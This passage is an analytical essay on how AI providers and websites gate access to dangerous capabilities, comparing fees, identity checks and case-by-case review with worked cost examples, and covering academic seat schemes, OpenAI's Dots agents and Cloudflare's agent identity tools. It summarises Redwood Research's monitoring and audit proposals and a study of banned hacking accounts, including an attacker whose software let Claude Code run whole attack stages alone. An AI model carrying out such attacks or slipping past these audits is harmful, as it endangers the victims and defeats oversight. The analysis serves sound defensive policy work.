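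Each company checks more when it gives a seat away than it normally does when it sells one. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) requires the head of the laboratory to pass verification and work at an accredited university or nonprofit institute. Even small companies don't qualify. Each laboratory can have only one plan, and Anthropic decides who is eligible "in its sole discretion". The laboratory must also be in a supported region and supply a valid payment method, even for free seats, which is a problem for anyone whose bank has closed their account. After 12 months, Anthropic charges the full price unless the laboratory cancels.

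OpenAI's scheme is for faculty members and postdoctoral researchers at eligible institutions in supported countries. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must have published relevant research within the past three years, and even then approval isn't guaranteed. The publication requirement excludes a scientist just returning from a long illness, and many people in outbreak response, who often write reports instead of papers.

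Neither scheme is designed to give access to restricted capabilities. When Anthropic announced its free seats, biologists and chemists were still limited to the weaker Opus models. Subsidised seats would save the outbreak laboratory money on ordinary work, but it would still need separate approval to use the restricted capabilities.

Grants of credits can reach people whom the seats miss. Any researcher can apply to Anthropic for up to $50,000 of credits per project, but somebody has to judge the project first. One recipient of its rare disease grants is the Violet Research Institute, which Anthropic describes as a small nonprofit that studies extremely rare genetic disorders. In security, Anthropic is starting its $35 million open-source fund with a few larger grants to organisations that help maintainers. This avoids reviewing thousands of small applications, but a volunteer benefits only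 if one of those organisations chooses their project.

The options for five kinds of applicant look like this:

| Applicant | Restricted abilities they can apply for | Free or subsidised use they can apply for |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer open-source maintainer | Anthropic's Defense Access, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | OpenAI's Daybreak credits |
| Independent biologist | None of OpenAI's biology programmes | Anthropic's research credits |
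| Laboratory at a US university | GPT-Rosalind, including the free academic plan | Free Claude and ChatGPT seats, research credits |
| University laboratory elsewhere | GPT-Rosalind by paid agreement or through the biodefence programme | The same seats, if OpenAI or Anthropic supports the country |
| Small biotechnology company | GPT-Rosalind by paid agreement or through the biodefence programme | Anthropic's research credits |

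Sponsorship by an institution, as Feldman and colleagues propose, could help the independent biologist, who wouldn't have to pay but would need a contact. Sponsors take a risk for little reward, so universities will prefer former colleagues to strangers. Scientific societies might be better sponsors because they serve members from many employers, but somebody would have to pay for their checks and insurance. Feldman and colleagues also treat failure to find a sponsor as a warning sign, which would be unfair until strangers have a realistic chance of finding one.

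The most direct way to make a fee fairer is to scale it to income. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters 100 times as much to the poor as to the rich, so the sacrifice would be equal if the rich paid 100 times as much. A provider might charge 0.1% of an organisation's annual budget. A company that spends $500 million a year would then pay $500,000, and a laboratory that spends $300,000 would pay $300.

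However, an attacker could set up a company with a budget of $10,000 and pay $10. To prevent that, the provider would have to examine the company's accounts and find out who owns it, which sellers of shell companies often failed to do. Every other discount has the same weakness. If poor applicants pay less, some people will pretend to be poor, so the provider has to check documents or use its judgement. Only a lower fee for everybody avoids this, but it would also be a weaker deterrent.

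A provider could still let anyone pay the full price unchecked and vet only those who ask for a discount. Only people who couldn't afford the full price would then have to give up their privacy by handing over their accounts and passports. A rich attacker would pay the full price and avoid the checks. The discount is much easier to justify when the provider has to vet everyone anyway, because it already knows who the outbreak laboratory is and needs only one more document to set a price the laboratory can afford.

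## Biology, hacking and autonomous agents: which gate suits which danger

The choice between a fee, an identity check and a review depends heavily on how harm grows with use. The harm from spam grows roughly in proportion to the number of messages, but answers about a pathogen may do no harm until somebody has enough of them to start an epidemic.

Redwood Research put rough numbers on this contrast in 2024. It assumed that a group might need only hundreds of queries to a model to cause a biological catastrophe. For hacking, it suggested that a provider could perhaps keep the damage below $100 million by limiting criminals to 100,000 queries. That allows for an average of $1,000 of damage per query.

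### When a price can work

Suppose a criminal gains $g$ from each query and the provider charges $f$. After $n$ queries the criminal's profit is $n(g-f)$, which is a loss at any volume once $f$ exceeds $g$. Honest users will go on paying only if a query is worth more than $f$ to them. If they value it at $v$, the provider needs a price that satisfies

$$g < f < v.$$

A fee can deter abuse even if it is smaller than the damage. A spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per message will stop at a fee of two-tenths of a cent, even if each message wastes a cent's worth of somebody's time, while a shop that earns five cents from each message to its customers will carry on. The fee doesn't have to stop every spammer, because driving away 90% of them removes about 90% of the spam.

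The gap between $g$ and $v$ is smaller for more skilled crime. Take an extortionist who needs 500 queries for each attempted break-in, succeeds one time in ten and then collects $10,000. The average attempt brings in $1,000, or $2 per query. A security tester who does $800 worth of work in a day with 400 queries also gets $2 per query. No price would deter the extortionist without also deterring the tester, so here the provider needs to know who its users are.

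An attacker who wants to cause a catastrophe will pay until the money runs out, because they aren't weighing the price against a profit. A group that has $30,000 and needs 300 queries can afford $100 for each. Stopping that group would take a higher price, and a virologist who sends 1,000 queries a year would then owe more than $100,000. Even if a price deterred nine out of ten such groups, the remaining one may be able to cause a catastrophe.

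Redwood's monitoring plans differ in the same way. In its examples, people audit the most suspicious 0.1% of biology queries but only 0.01% of hacking queries. If a provider couldn't check every customer's identity, Redwood would have it estimate the total damage from hacking and start identity checks once the estimate reached a threshold. That plan is sensible when harm builds up gradually, because the early losses are a warning, but in biology the first loss could be an epidemic.

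Redwood expected identity checks for hacking to be awkward because a provider's main model would inevitably be able to hack, so the provider might have to check every customer. Anthropic and OpenAI now avoid this with account-level safeguards, which let them check only the people who want to use the models for restricted security work.

Access to biology capabilities has become harder to gate since 2024. A model used to help a certificate holder who turned to terrorism less than it helped an amateur. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic now says Fable 5 can beat experts on some biology tasks. If models also help experts, a credential that proves expertise is less reassuring, and the provider has more reason to review the particular project.

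### The most dangerous hackers are not the busiest

Some hacking is more like biological misuse than like spam. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

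The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk, with a correlation of only 0.27. The median account used 16 techniques. One attacker with the maximum risk score of 100 had broken into government and critical infrastructure systems in several countries. This attacker used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but stood out by building software that let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carry out whole stages of the attack by itself.

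How attackers used the model was a better guide to risk. Only 54 of the 832 used it for lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique predicted risk as well.

Guru and colleagues counted techniques, not queries, so we can't tell from their figures how a price per query would have worked. Still, a price can't make hacking unprofitable for a spy who wants a government's files, because the spy isn't doing it for profit. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of that rise, but if the trend is real, pricing can deal with a shrinking share of criminal hacking.

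A provider therefore has good reason to treat hacking as two dangers. It can control bulk phishing and crude malware with prices, account limits and classifiers, but it should review any applicant who wants help moving through a live network, however few queries they plan to send. Anthropic's separate tiers for defensive work and for attacks on real systems roughly match this division.

### Who may run an agent

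In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working on a user's goals between conversations. A dot has its own cloud computer and can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. At first, individuals needed a Pro plan, which costs at least $100 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Dots to its $20 Plus plan on 2 December.

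Computing power seems to have determined how quickly OpenAI expanded access to dots. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company started with Pro users because dots use a lot of computing power and because a limited launch would help OpenAI and its users learn what people do with them. OpenAI attributed the December expansion to greater efficiency. Forlini reports that the company put the cost of its newer GPT-6.2 Sol at about one-seventh of GPT-6 Astra's on harder everyday tasks.

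Vetting played little part in the launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list limits on plan, region and age (18 or over) but no identity check. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, using ChatGPT doesn't generally require even a phone number, though getting a first API key does. OpenAI says users who have to verify their age go through Persona, which may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country.

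For everyday tasks this is defensible, because most of the harm an ordinary agent can do adds up gradually. A Plus subscription also doesn't loosen the safeguards on hacking, which still requires Daybreak approval. But a flat monthly fee is a weak way to control an agent, since the cost of each act falls as the agent does more. Suppose a dot could send 30,000 emails a month and each earned a spammer a tenth of a cent. The spammer would make $30 from a $20 subscription and could do the same with every account they opened. An extra charge of a tenth of a cent per email would turn that $10 profit into a $20 loss, while someone who sends 200 emails a month would pay an extra 20 cents.

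OpenAI checks some of an agent's actions more strictly than it checks who may use one. Its ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, gives the agent a payment token instead of the user's card number. The user reviews the items and total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time. A spending limit could then replace some approvals while still capping the possible loss.

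These approvals protect users from their own agents. They don't protect other people from a user who means harm, since a fraudster will scan a fingerprint to approve a fraud. Those people have to rely on OpenAI's safeguards or on the websites the agent visits.

### Which agents a website lets in

More than half the traffic to websites that use Cloudflare, a company that protects sites and delivers their pages, is now automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Some of it comes from crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, and a growing part comes from agents doing tasks for people. To decide which of these visitors to admit, site owners must choose between fees, identity checks and case-by-case approval, as AI providers do.

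Cloudflare introduced pay per crawl, its tool for charging crawlers, in July 2025. When a crawler requests a protected page, it receives a "payment required" error code and a price (one cent in an example from Cloudflare). The crawler can then pay, but only if Cloudflare has verified it.

The verification uses Web Bot Auth, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. The operator of a crawler or agent creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a fixed place on its own web domain. The software signs each request with the private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. An impostor using a well-known crawler's name can't produce its signature without the private key.

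The fee depends on this identity check because Cloudflare needed a way to charge a particular crawler without letting others pose as it. In December 2025, Cloudflare also began requiring crawlers to include their payment offer in the signed part of the request, so that nobody can alter the price or reuse an old request with a different price (Cloudflare, 2025).

Site owners also keep discretion over which crawlers get in. They set one price for the whole site but can let chosen crawlers in free, and their existing security rules apply before any charge, so they can block a crawler that is willing to pay. Similar discretion at an AI company is more worrying because only a few companies offer the strongest models, while a crawler blocked by one website can still visit millions of others.

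Charging per page works well against bulk copying. At one cent a page, a company that copies a million pages pays $10,000, while a user whose agent reads five pages to compare televisions pays five cents. Charging works less well against break-ins. Suppose an agent tries stolen passwords, one in 100 works, and each account it opens is worth $5. Each attempt is then worth five cents on average, so a one-cent charge won't stop the agent.

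Newer tools make identity less central. In July 2026 Cloudflare opened a waiting list for a service that lets sites charge for any page, dataset or software tool (Lohe, 2026, *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*). Buyers pay through x402, the protocol for software customers, using stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value). In August the company announced wallets for agents, with identity optional (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*). An agent that pays without identifying itself passes through something close to a pure fee gate.

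Cloudflare's chief executive has suggested that sites may also charge agents less if they explain why they are visiting, according to *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026). This discount would give agents a reason to lie about their purpose. A site could trust the explanation more if the agent signed it and risked losing a good record by lying.

Card networks offer another route. OpenAI built its wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and purchases keep the usual card protections for eligible disputes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). A card payment also leads back to a bank that should know its customer, which a stablecoin payment may not. But some retailers ban AI agents, Steele notes in Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), and a shop's fraud filters may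 block an agent even when its user has approved the purchase.

| Method | What the website learns | What it is good at stopping | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature alone | Which service sent the request | Impostors posing as a known service | A new service with no record |
| Pay per crawl | A verified service will pay | Bulk copying | A copier with enough money |
| Agent wallet without identity | The visitor can pay | Bulk requests worth less than the price | Anyone who gains more than the price |
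| Card payment through ChatGPT Wallet | A user approved this purchase | Purchases the user never wanted | A dishonest user |

### Agent IDs that lead to a person

A signature identifies the company that runs an agent, but one company may run agents for millions of people. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites can see the company but not the user. Suppose 1,000 people visit a ticket shop through the same agent service and one of them is hoarding tickets. If the shop can recognise only the service, it has to either put up with the hoarder or block all 1,000 people.

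Cloudflare's answer is a Hashed User ID, which lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A hash is a code calculated from other data, such as an account number. The same number always gives the same code, but it is hard to recover the number from the code. The ticket shop could block the hoarder's code without learning anyone's name. A new coalition, whose members Rijo says are unnamed, is taking agent identity to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet.

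A hashed ID identifies an account, and a banned ticket hoarder can open another. Even if each account costs $20, opening new accounts is profitable for anyone who makes more than $20 from concert tickets before each ban.

To tie an agent to a responsible person, the agent service would have to verify its users and record which account belongs to whom. It could then send the website a signed message giving the service's name, a code for the verified person, and what that person has allowed the agent to do. The service would reveal the person's name only under a court order. The website could enforce a ban, a victim would have someone to sue, and a shop could refuse an agent that tried to spend more than its user had authorised.

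Privacy depends on the design of the code. If every website received the same code for a person, the sites could combine their records and track that person across the internet. A different code for each site would prevent this, but someone banned from one site would then look like a new user at the next. The once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed make the same compromise, giving each person one name per community.

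Requiring a verified person behind every agent would be excessive. A one-cent fee is enough when an agent wants to read a news article. A website has a better case for requiring identity checks when an agent wants to open a bank account or submit 500 job applications. Some agents have no company to vouch for them, because people can run open-weight models on their own computers. Websites could charge those agents a fee for low-risk actions and ask their owners to verify their identity for the rest.

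### 10,000 applicants and ten attackers

An example with invented numbers shows how much harm an attacker must be able to do before a review is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 honest people and ten attackers want a restricted capability, and access is worth $2,000 to the average honest applicant.

| | Fee | Identity | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants admitted | 60% | 92% | 75% |
| Attackers admitted | 80% | 40% | 15% |
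| Loss to each honest person kept out | $500 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost of checking each applicant | None | $5 | $500 |
| Total cost apart from attacks | $2.0 million | $1.65 million | $10.0 million |
| Attackers admitted, out of ten | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |

People who won't pay a fee lose only $500 on average because they tend to be the ones who value access least. Identity checks and reviews turn people away regardless of how much they value access, so those people lose the full $2,000. The fee itself doesn't count as a cost because the provider receives it.

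Case-by-case approval costs $10.0 million, half of which pays for reviewers and half of which is the loss to the 2,500 honest people they refuse. Identity checks cost only about $50,000 to run, so nearly all the cost of the identity gate is the loss to the 800 honest people it refuses.

Let $H$ be the expected harm, in millions of dollars, from each attacker who gets in. The total cost, also in millions, is $1.65 + 4H$ with identity checks and $10.0 + 1.5H$ with case-by-case approval. The two are equal when $H$ is about 3.3.

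| Expected harm per admitted attacker | Fee | Identity | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2.8 million | $2.1 million | $10.2 million |
| $1 million | $10.0 million | $5.7 million | $11.5 million |
| $10 million | $82.0 million | $41.7 million | $25.0 million |

An identity check is enough for an extortionist who would cost small companies $300,000, because that harm is well below the break-even point. If someone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an epidemic that costs $10 billion, the expected harm is $10 million, which is well above it.

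The break-even point moves a long way if the assumptions change:

| Change | Judgement beats identity above |
|---|---|
| None | $3.3 million |
| Reviewers refuse only 8% of honest applicants | $2.0 million |
| Reviewers admit three attackers instead of 1.5 | $8.4 million |
| Seven attackers pass the identity check with borrowed documents | $1.5 million |
| Only one attacker applies | $33 million |
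| Only 1,000 honest people apply | $0.34 million |

The number of honest applicants per attacker matters most here. With a tenth as many honest applicants per attacker, review is worthwhile at about a tenth of the harm, so fairly modest dangers can justify review in a small tier. Providers can count applicants, but they can only guess how many attackers there are and how many get past each gate. The example is therefore more useful for seeing which facts matter than for setting a threshold.

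### When the fee wins

Under the original assumptions, the fee is worse than the identity check no matter how much harm an attacker would do. It admits twice as many attackers and costs slightly more even if they do no harm. The fee can be the better choice only if the attackers or the honest applicants differ from those assumed.

Suppose the attackers want money, and the fee is higher than most of them expect to earn. If the fee keeps out nine of the ten, its total cost is $2.0 million plus $H$. That is less than the cost of identity checks once $H$ exceeds about $117,000, and less than the cost of case-by-case approval at every level of harm.

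A fee can also be better than an identity check if many honest people can't pass the check. If the check admitted only 80% of them, it would cost $4.05 million before any attacks, and the fee would be better as long as each admitted attacker caused less than about $510,000 of harm. Agents that read web pages may be an extreme case, because few people would upload a passport to read an article and an agent that misuses the page does little damage.

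Both results assume that people who won't pay don't much want access. If they are instead too poor to pay, and each loses $2,000 like everyone else, the fee costs $8.0 million. Then, even if the fee keeps out nine of the ten attackers, it beats the identity check only when the harm exceeds about $2.1 million. A provider that wants to justify a fee should find out why people are dropping out. A cheap test would be to offer a random sample of them free access and see how much they use it.

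### Combining the gates

A provider could combine gates by verifying the identity of everyone who wants a restricted capability, taking a deposit from those who want to use it in large volumes, and reviewing only the people who want the most dangerous permissions.

In the example, suppose 500 of the 10,000 honest applicants need the top tier, and all ten attackers want it. Everyone takes the $5 identity check, which again costs $1.65 million, including the losses of the 800 honest people it refuses. Reviewers then assess the 460 honest applicants and four attackers still seeking the top tier, which costs $232,000. They wrongly refuse 115 people, who lose $230,000 in total even if the lower tier is worth nothing to them. The whole system costs about $2.1 million, compared with $10.0 million for reviewing everyone.

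If the two checks fail independently, 40% of the ten attackers pass the identity check and 15% of those pass the review, so on average 0.6 attackers reach the top tier. The real number is probably higher, because someone who can fake an identity well may also be good at deceiving a reviewer. At worst, every attacker who could fool the reviewers also passes the identity check, and 1.5 reach the top tier, the same as if the provider had reviewed everyone. Adding the review to the identity check is worthwhile if an attacker in the top tier would cause more than about $136,000 of harm, or $185,000 in the worst case.

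The deposit addresses harm that accumulates over many requests in the lower tier. It deters misuse when the expected forfeit exceeds the gain, and misusers who send more requests are also easier to detect. Suppose a verified user can send 1,000 sensitive requests a month without a deposit, and a criminal earns five cents from each. The criminal can make at most $50 a month within that limit. To send 20,000 requests and make $1,000, they would have to pay a deposit. If the provider has a 50% chance of catching them at that volume, any deposit above $2,000 should deter them.

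The criminal could avoid the deposit by spreading the requests over 20 borrowed identities, so the deposit also needs an identity check. Volunteers and small laboratories that stay within 1,000 requests don't have to pay the deposit, which removes much of its unfairness.

The provider would also have to decide which permissions belong in the top tier. These would include the virology and toxicology that Fable 5 still blocks by default, and attacks on live networks. Redwood Research adds fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data. A customer could teach the model something dangerous that the provider's monitors can't detect because they lack the same knowledge, so Redwood suggests allowing fine-tuning only under large corporate contracts.

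After approval, the provider can respond to suspicious queries in steps. Redwood suggests that if people can audit only the most suspicious 0.2% of queries, software might refuse the top 2% or send them to a weaker model. The software would also pause any user with many queries awaiting audit. Pausing matters more for agents, which can send hundreds of requests while an auditor reads the first one.

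Most of the saving disappears if too many people need the top tier. If 5,000 of the honest applicants asked for it instead of 500, the review would add $4.6 million to the cost of the identity check and would be worthwhile only if the harm per attacker exceeded about $1.35 million. A provider can keep the top tier small by making the lower tier good enough for most legitimate work, as Anthropic did when it let Fable 5 answer more ordinary biology questions.
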